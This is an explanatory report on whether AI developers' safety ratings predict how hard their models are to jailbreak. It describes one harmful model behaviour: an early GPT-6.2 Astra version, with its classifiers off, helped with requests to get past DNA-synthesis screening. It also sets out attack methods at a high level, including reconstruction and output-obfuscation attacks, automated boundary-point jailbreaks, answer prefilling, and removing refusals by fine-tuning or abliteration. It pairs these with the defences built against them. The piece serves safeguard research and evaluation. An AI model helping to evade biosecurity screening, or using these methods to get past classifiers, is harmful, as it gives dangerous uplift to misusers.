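If ratings predicted resistance because the rated practices caused it, the index's Risk Assessment scores should be a better predictor than its Governance and Accountability scores. Governance and Accountability covers things like legal structures and whistleblower policies, which can't stop a jailbreak directly. Risk Assessment includes testing and bug bounties, which are much closer to the work of building safeguards.

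| Measure of resistance | Correlation with Risk Assessment | Correlation with Governance and Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| HarmBench | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Agent Red Teaming | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Governance predicts at least as well on all three measures. The differences are too small, and the companies too few, to show that it is the better predictor. But the result suggests that ratings partly reflect a general quality of the company, such as its wealth, maturity or how seriously its leaders take safety. Governance may also help indirectly, if a company's structure shields safeguard engineers from pressure to launch early.

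#### Money

A rich company can pay for policy staff who write good safety frameworks and for engineers who build good classifiers. The institute can't test this explanation, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on security.

Wealth alone does not make a developer's models resistant to jailbreaks. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, but its flagship model was cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could meet their minimum standard at low cost, with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. If they are right, the companies with less resistant models mainly lacked the will or the time to add those defences.

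How a company spends its money probably matters more. Davies credits targeted investment for the improvements his team has seen. Timm and colleagues believe the strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic introduced its layered defences in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced its own that July, so both had about a year's experience with them when the tests took place.

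#### Staff

The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose model was the cheapest of the four to jailbreak. At Alibaba Cloud, whose model tied for the best HarmBench score, the team that builds the Qwen models and the company's security team both work on safety. But xAI's model also did fairly well on HarmBench, scoring 0.91. And xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff that outsiders don't know about.

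A developer's funding comes before its safety work and can improve both its rating and its models' resistance, so a fair comparison should hold funding constant. But hiring security engineers is one of the ways a careful company makes its models harder to jailbreak, so comparing only companies with equally large safety teams would remove part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

### Are the safer models just more capable?

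Highly rated companies also tend to have very capable models. If capable models resist jailbreaks better because they understand requests better, ratings would predict resistance even if safety practices had no effect.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this worry in *Safetywashing*, which asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score for each model. This technique finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, which here captured about 71% of the variation in scores. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

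| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

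For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were therefore much like ability tests, and a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. On the last two benchmarks, more capable models behaved worse. The researchers concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, and that benchmark designers should measure and report the correlation.

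The institute takes account of this work in its index. It says it uses the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, including Agent Red Teaming, because they correlate little with general ability. If that still holds for current models, capability is unlikely to explain the 0.92 correlation between practices and Agent Red Teaming.

#### The 2025 competition

Better evidence on attacks came from a public competition that Gray Swan and AISI held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight companies for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Participants tried to make them break their rules, either by messaging them directly or by hiding instructions in material the agents read. They didn't know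 which models they were attacking. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

Anthropic's Claude models were the hardest to break. Anthropic also ranked first in the index published that July, which fits the idea that better-rated developers have more resistant models. Still, participants broke every model many times and eventually got each one to misbehave in every way they were asked to try.

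To study the role of capability, the organisers compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how often attacks that had worked on other models also worked on it. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent:

- OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different levels of resistance.
- GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and much better on ability tests, without a matching improvement in resistance.
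- Letting a model reason for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

AISI estimated that capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. With around 20 models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance alone almost one time in five, so the estimate is compatible with no effect or a moderate one.

The organisers found that models from the same company often had similar weaknesses. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though the two GPT models differ in size. This suggests that the developer matters, although the cause could be shared training data rather than shared safety methods. The difference between o3-mini and o4-mini shows that one company's models can still vary a lot.

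#### What later tests add

A follow-up competition on prompt injection again found only a weak link between capability and resistance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more capable models but the easiest to break.

These results don't contradict Ren and colleagues, who studied a much wider range of models. The weakest of theirs had only half a billion parameters, while the competitions used leading models of similar ability, among which an effect of capability is harder to detect. So capability could still explain part of the gap between the strongest companies in the index and weaker ones such as DeepSeek.

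Capability is also more likely to matter in tests that use a fixed set of attacks, as FAR.AI's did. But it probably can't explain why jailbreaking some flagship models cost more than fifty times as much as jailbreaking others. Grok 4.5 was newer than Grok 4.3 but no harder to jailbreak outside biology. Capability may also affect resistance indirectly, because a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon has a stronger reason to invest in safeguards.

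### What would settle the question

Including more companies would make a correlation easier to detect, but there may not be enough of them. If the true correlation between ratings and resistance were 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, and the index covers only nine. Testing several models from each company would make each company's result more precise, but it would not increase the number of independent companies.

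A more practical approach is to follow the same companies over time and see whether a model becomes harder to jailbreak after its developer's practices improve. The analysis could use an equation like this one, for each company in each round of tests:

resistance = company effect + round effect + b × earlier rating + c × capability + error

The company effect is a constant for each company, which absorbs lasting advantages such as wealth. The round effect allows for changes in the attacks and the attackers' skill. With capability held fixed, b measures how much a model's resistance changes when its developer's rating changes. The rating should come from months before the test, because safeguards take time to build. It should also leave out benchmark results, to avoid circularity.

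xAI would be an informative case, because its index score nearly halved between July 2025 and July 2026. If practices matter, Grok should have lost ground to its competitors over that year or soon after. The published tests can't show whether it did, because testers changed their attacks and scoring too much between models.

Some of the necessary data is starting to appear. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection competition six times, from late 2025 to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. A similar series for jailbreaks would be ideal, with the same requests in every round, separate results for the model alone and the full product, and a measure of over-refusal. Ratings are now scarcer than test results, since the institute has published only about two editions of its index in that period.

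AISI may already have the best data on jailbreaks. It has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, using expert attackers who can adapt to each one. According to the UK government's summary, protection "still varies across companies". But AISI did not intend its public report to compare developers, so outsiders can't match its results to the ratings. Publishing the results by company, even after a delay to let developers fix the weaknesses, would allow a much better test than the current figures do.

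## Which practices make a model harder to jailbreak?

Testing a system before and after changing one safeguard gives better evidence of which practices work than ratings of companies, which can't separate one practice from another. Anthropic has published tests like this for its classifiers, and SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before and after a correction made just ahead of launch. The evidence for refusal training, reasoning and bug bounties is less direct.

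### Training on attacks

Adversarial training works best when it uses varied attacks. If the attacks are too alike, the model may learn to refuse one wording of an attack but still comply with another. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak that testers find into a reusable template and testing it in combination with others. A developer can then put hundreds of requests into the same template, which makes the model more likely to learn to recognise the technique.

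Leading developers seem to have largely dealt with older jailbreak techniques. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. Disguising the text in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept adjusting after each attempt. Training on known attacks would produce this pattern, but so could classifiers.

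Learned refusals are weak when nothing else protects the model. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model that relied on its safety training alone. In a study published in February 2026, AISI's experts attacked two of the best-defended systems. A basic human-written jailbreak was enough to get past the main models' refusals, and the experts found such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the systems' classifiers.

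Developers pay for adversarial training once, when they train the model, and it adds nothing to the cost of each answer. But it can increase over-refusal, since a model trained on many harmful requests inside stories may start refusing harmless stories.

### Reasoning about the rules

Some developers also train a model to reason about its rules before it answers. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the model learns to write out its reasoning about a request, including which instructions conflict and which should take priority. In principle, this helps with requests in unusual formats. If a model decodes an encoded request while reasoning, it can recognise the content and apply a rule it already knows, even if it was never trained to refuse requests in that code.

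More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues suggest this is because the model has more chances to notice a trick and the developer has more text to monitor. The effect ranges from almost nothing in the 2025 agent competition to nearly 45 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast in Conley and Chang's tests. Both results come from changing how much a model reasons, so they don't isolate the effect of training it to reason about safety rules.

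Reasoning makes every answer slower and more expensive, including answers to harmless questions. It can also fail if an attacker gives a false but plausible justification and the model accepts it.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented system-level safeguard. The company starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. (Anthropic uses the same word for the document that describes Claude's values, which is separate.)

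*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how the rules become a filter:

1. The researchers use the rules to generate large numbers of artificial prompts and answers, some permitted and some forbidden.
2. They vary the examples, for instance by changing the language or style, so that the classifiers don't depend on particular wording.
3. They add a large pool of harmless prompts and answers to reduce false alarms.
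4. They train one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer as it appears, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. But the classifiers cover only the subjects in the rules. The versions in Anthropic's studies are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not help with harassing a neighbour.

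Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that an early prototype of the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with artificial attacks. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points (about one request in 260) and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

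This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers compared the model with and without the classifiers. But the attacks were artificial, so in early 2025 Anthropic also invited the public to try a challenge with eight levels, each of which required getting the model to answer a forbidden question. According to an unofficial copy of the company's account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 active participants sent over 300,000 messages. Four of them passed all eight levels, and one of those four had a true universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and swapping sensitive words for innocent ones.

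### Two weaknesses and their repair

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still got past the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through other text and has the model put them together, so the prompt looks harmless to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. The output classifier receives only the answer and may mistake it for a recipe.

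These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Because the two attacks lowered accuracy by such different amounts, the researchers worried that someone could find a third that lowers it even less.

The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. If the prompt sets up a code, the classifier can use the prompt to decode the answer. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front, which checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier didn't refuse anything itself, many false alarms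 were acceptable.

### Monitoring a model's activations

The latest version is cheaper still because its first check uses work the model has already done. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w·a + b

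Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A standard function then converts the score z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

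The difficult part is training the probe to judge an answer before it is finished. The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token as equally harmful, the probe would learn to distrust ordinary openings. The researchers made two changes:

- They averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block.
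- They gave each position a weight proportional to e^z, using the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0, and harmless openings have little influence.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from people trying to get help with weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it, only slightly more than got past a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes the combined result look slightly better than it is, but an equal mixture did nearly as well.

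A probe may also be harder to evade than a text-only classifier, since an attacker controls the words but not the model's internal response to them. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Developers also have to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe relies on one model's activations.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of their scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier.

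### How much better is the new version?

The researchers had people try to get each design to answer eight questions about weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got useful answers to more than five. An answer was useful if it had at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
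|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier on its own. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which makes it hard for a large developer to argue that good classifiers require too much compute.

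Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but most of that drop seems to come from better tuning, which the older design could also have had. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design cut refusals by about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The evidence on resistance is only suggestive, because successful attacks were so rare. The three newer designs had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the older one had 13 in 695,000. If every attempt were independent and all the designs were equally good, a difference this large in favour of the newer ones would appear a little under 5% of the time. There are too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer designs against one another. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate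 as the two-classifier design, it would still have had 0 or 1 vulnerabilities about half the time. The researchers also changed the prizes and questions between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

Universal jailbreaks were also harder to find in the newer designs. Attackers found four for the older design that answered all eight questions, and reported taking an average of 27 hours. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-classifier design, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers found none in about 1,700 hours on the final system, though a different group might have, as happened with the two-classifier design.

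### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high a score must be before the system blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more attacks and more harmless requests. Anthropic explained this choice when it described the hacking classifiers for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. It sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
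- High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as breaking into a company's network to test its security. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk uses, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic considers these mostly defensive but still blocks a large fraction of them.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

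Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin for biology was also wide at launch, but Anthropic later narrowed it so that the classifier would block many fewer harmless questions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Most people never ask about viruses or software exploits, so the blocked requests come disproportionately from biologists and security specialists, who may find the product frustrating or useless for their work. An average refusal rate of 0.05% across all users, or one request in 2,000, doesn't show this difference.

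### Time to jailbreak and the case for investment

AISI has attacked systems from several companies, so its results are a useful check on developers' own figures. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, but over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

In its December 2025 report, AISI agreed with Davies that the improvement came mostly from the effort and resources companies put into defences. It named three additions: safety training such as deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as constitutional classifiers, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

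This view is supported by the weak link between general capability and resistance, and by the fact that a single model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but 10 minutes for other harmful ones. AISI also worked with the companies on their safeguards, so its staff probably know more about what changed than they can publish. But the 40-fold increase compares only two systems, and AISI doesn't name their developers or give figures for spending or staff. Without a separate measure of effort, the reasoning could become circular, because we might assume a developer invested heavily in a system that took seven hours to jailbreak, then use that investment to explain the seven hours.

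In Anthropic's comparisons, adding a particular safeguard made jailbreaks much less likely to work, an effect that spending figures alone could not show. AISI's results most plausibly mean that investment helps when it pays for defences like these and the company uses them. AISI notes that a company's choice of which models get its best safeguards affects how well each one resists attack.

Developers also have to keep strengthening their safeguards as their models improve. A stronger model may be able to process a language or code that the smaller classifier monitoring it can't, and an attacker can use that language or code to get past the classifier. The stronger model would then be easier to jailbreak unless the developer also upgraded the classifier.

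#### An automated attack in 2026

In February 2026, AISI showed that hours of human attack are no longer enough to measure a system's security. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks using only whether the system blocks each input. It was the first fully automated attack known to beat Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which human attackers had fully beaten only once in more than 3,700 hours. It also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

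| System attacked | Average score on biological misuse questions | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitutional classifiers | 25.5%, or 68% with additional prompting | 660,000 | about $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 800,000 | about $210 |

The scores reflect how many of the important technical details the answers contained. Before the attack, the average score for Anthropic's system was zero.

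The low prices exclude most of the work. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary user who sent hundreds of thousands of suspicious requests would probably lose access long before the attack succeeded. AISI doesn't specify which version of Constitutional Classifiers it tested, so the result may not apply to the version with probes that Anthropic described a month earlier.

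The attack exposes a weakness in any defence that checks one conversation at a time. AISI recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, to spot an attacker who is slowly working out a classifier's limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added defences against this particular attack, but AISI hasn't published a measurement of how well they work. The AISI blog listed no second trends report by late October 2026, so there is no newer public figure to compare with the seven hours.

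### Outside attackers and fast repairs

Outside testing makes a model harder to jailbreak only if the developer fixes what the testers find. Davies says his team found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, then worked with the companies to fix them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it used the result to strengthen its defences.

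Repairs to a model's defenses can add up. Attackers beat the 2025 version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers by hiding the link between prompt and answer, and Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks both, which fixed a whole category of weakness. Blocking the exact text of a known attack achieves much less, because Timm and colleagues used reworded public techniques that still worked well against two of the four flagship models.

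Prizes cost little compared with training a leading model, but checking reports takes skilled staff, and people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle when each attempt must be classed as either a jailbreak or not.

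Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Under the draft scale, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone could defend against it, but would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic is collecting reports on Fable 5 through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. A shared scale could help developers decide what to fix first, but a company that scores its own jailbreaks has an incentive to score them low.

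### A correction before launch

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before releasing it. SecureBio tested several versions with different safeguards, including one with the biology classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

One of the tests measures an AI agent's willingness and ability to help someone get past the screening for dangerous sequences at companies that make DNA to order. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% with all its biological safeguards removed, so it had considerable ability to help, which made its willingness to refuse important.

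| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Corrected version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with full public safeguards | 100% |

With their classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra helped with nearly all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, which reduced the immediate danger but still taught the user methods that might work on a dangerous sequence.

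SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the version with its classifiers off refused every request. Given this sequence, the outside test very likely led to the correction.

Testing only the public product would have missed the flaw, because the classifiers blocked every request throughout. The flaw still mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. This is a good practical reason to test a model both with and without its outer safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommend.

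The test contained ordinary requests, not jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the corrected version resists attack. OpenAI also knew which task the model had failed, so a perfect score on that task a week later is weaker evidence about other dangerous requests than a perfect score on a new task would be.

### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on the industry's common defences, called the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, a model should have reasonable, up-to-date protection against the 67 attack techniques in their collection and combinations of them. No known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably produce usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

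The researchers argue that it is hard to say how secure a model must be, but that a model is plainly not secure enough if a cheap automated search can find an attack, because the developer could have run the same search first. This standard, like the team's tests, covers only fixed attacks and doesn't limit how often a model refuses harmless requests. Of the four flagship models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 clearly fell short of it.

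To reach the standard, the researchers recommend several layers of defence:

- Monitor the model's private reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to comply even if the final answer is in code.
- Monitor its activations with probes or similar classifiers.
- Check prompts and answers with independent filters that can read common codes and take the whole conversation into account.
- Train the model to give its developer's instructions priority over a user's attempts to cancel them.
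- Test combinations of attacks as well as single techniques.

FAR.AI didn't add these defences to a weaker model and retest it, so its claim that any leading developer could meet the standard cheaply is a judgment based on experience. FAR.AI has also helped test versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which it now holds up as an example. Anthropic's own measurements make the claim of low cost believable, at least for the classifiers.

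The researchers name two developers that already use layered defences, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

Google and xAI use some of the same defences, including blocks on dangerous biology requests in their services. Biology was the only one of FAR.AI's five areas in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks. Both companies appear to have protected biology first, and they would have to protect the other four areas to meet the standard.

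## Does releasing a model's weights change the answer?

The classifiers that made such a difference in Anthropic's tests run on computers the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that protection on every copy other people run. It also can't ban a suspicious user, fix copies people have already downloaded, or withdraw the model. Deciding whether to publish the weights is therefore itself a safety practice.

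Birch's chatbot took ten hours to jailbreak with its classifiers on and 20 minutes with them off. If Birch published the weights, anyone could run a copy at home without the classifiers, so a jailbreak would take only the 20 minutes. Someone who trained the model to stop refusing wouldn't need a jailbreak.

### Prompts and tampering

Resistance to prompts is how well a model's refusals hold when an attacker can only send it text, and resistance to tampering is how well they hold when the attacker can change its weights. Most published scores cover only resistance to prompts. Maple and colleagues, for instance, left changes to the weights out of their benchmark, although every model they tested was open-weight.

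A model can resist jailbreak prompts well but be easy to compromise through its weights, because refusal is a learned behavior. Training made refusals more likely, so more training can make them less likely, often with little damage to the model's knowledge. Even a model that has learned to recognise every common disguise for a harmful request can be trained to answer such requests. Attackers can also edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a method known as abliteration.

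*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, reports that less than $200 of extra training cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. Larger models are harder to alter, and some lose ability in the process, but researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

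An attacker with the weights can choose the cheaper route:

cost of misuse = the lower of (cost of finding a jailbreak, cost of removing refusals) + cost of running the model

FAR.AI's search put the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 with prompts above $14,000. If an open-weight model resisted prompts equally well but its refusals cost $200 to remove, its resistance to prompts would add almost nothing to an attacker's costs. Most people can't afford the hardware to run the largest models at home, but one group that has the hardware could host a copy without refusals and sell access to everyone else.

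Anyone who runs a model can also write the opening of its answer, without changing the weights. FAR.AI used this technique against Kimi K3.1 Pro, and *Security Stress Test* reports that an attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also relied on it. The developer of a closed model can choose not to offer customers that option.

The Combating Terrorism Center article includes a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. But the pilot used no jailbreaks, so it shows only that an open-weight model can refuse plain requests as well as a closed one. Two models whose safety training had already been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

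### The same developer, open and closed

Comparing an open and a closed model from the same company holds much of the organisation constant, including its policies and safety staff. The best example is OpenAI, which in August 2025 published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models it had trained to refuse using the same kinds of methods it used for its closed models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included gpt-oss in a comparison published that September, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American models complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. The article gives no separate figure for gpt-oss. If the range includes gpt-oss, the open model resisted these prompts about as well as the closed ones.

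In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. This deliberate tampering undid the model's safety training, even though OpenAI is among the best-rated developers.

Open-weight and closed models still differ in size, age, training data and the protections around them. The closest match for gpt-oss is o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. But OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, which it did not do for o4-mini.

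Google's Gemma and Gemini would be another useful pair to compare, but none of the main tests includes both. MLCommons tested Gemma but no closed models, and FAR.AI's leaderboard included Gemini but not Gemma. The two tests are too different for their results to be compared.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals as part of a larger study, which OpenAI used to decide whether to release gpt-oss. Earlier reports on open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argued that these estimates missed the main danger, because a determined attacker would alter the model first.

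They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from nothing. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in two areas:

- In biology, they removed its refusals, trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.
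- In hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles, with access to a computer terminal and a web browser.

The biology training made a large difference. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all. The altered version scored above 20%, the approximate baseline for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

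The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

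The hacking training achieved little. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, it failed every simulated network attack, as did o3.

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The altered version was generally the strongest, but OpenAI hadn't given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level.

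This suits open release much better than a jailbreak score does, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures what the model can do without them. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Asking only whether a release adds much to existing risk can also mislead developers. If each of ten releases is slightly more dangerous than the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows. Wallace and colleagues make this point and say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

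Halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training made no visible difference to its scores. That is disappointing, because leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is one of the few safeguards that could survive tampering. An attacker can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing, but has to supply any knowledge it never learned. OpenAI's filter may have been too weak to show the benefit.

### What other developers did in 2026

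Few similar studies seem to have followed OpenAI's. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, no major developer of open-weight models had shown publicly whether the refusals in its newest large models could withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. The author thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks.

The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights later, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Z.ai said it was delaying the weights because of the model's hacking ability. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, called this the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay.

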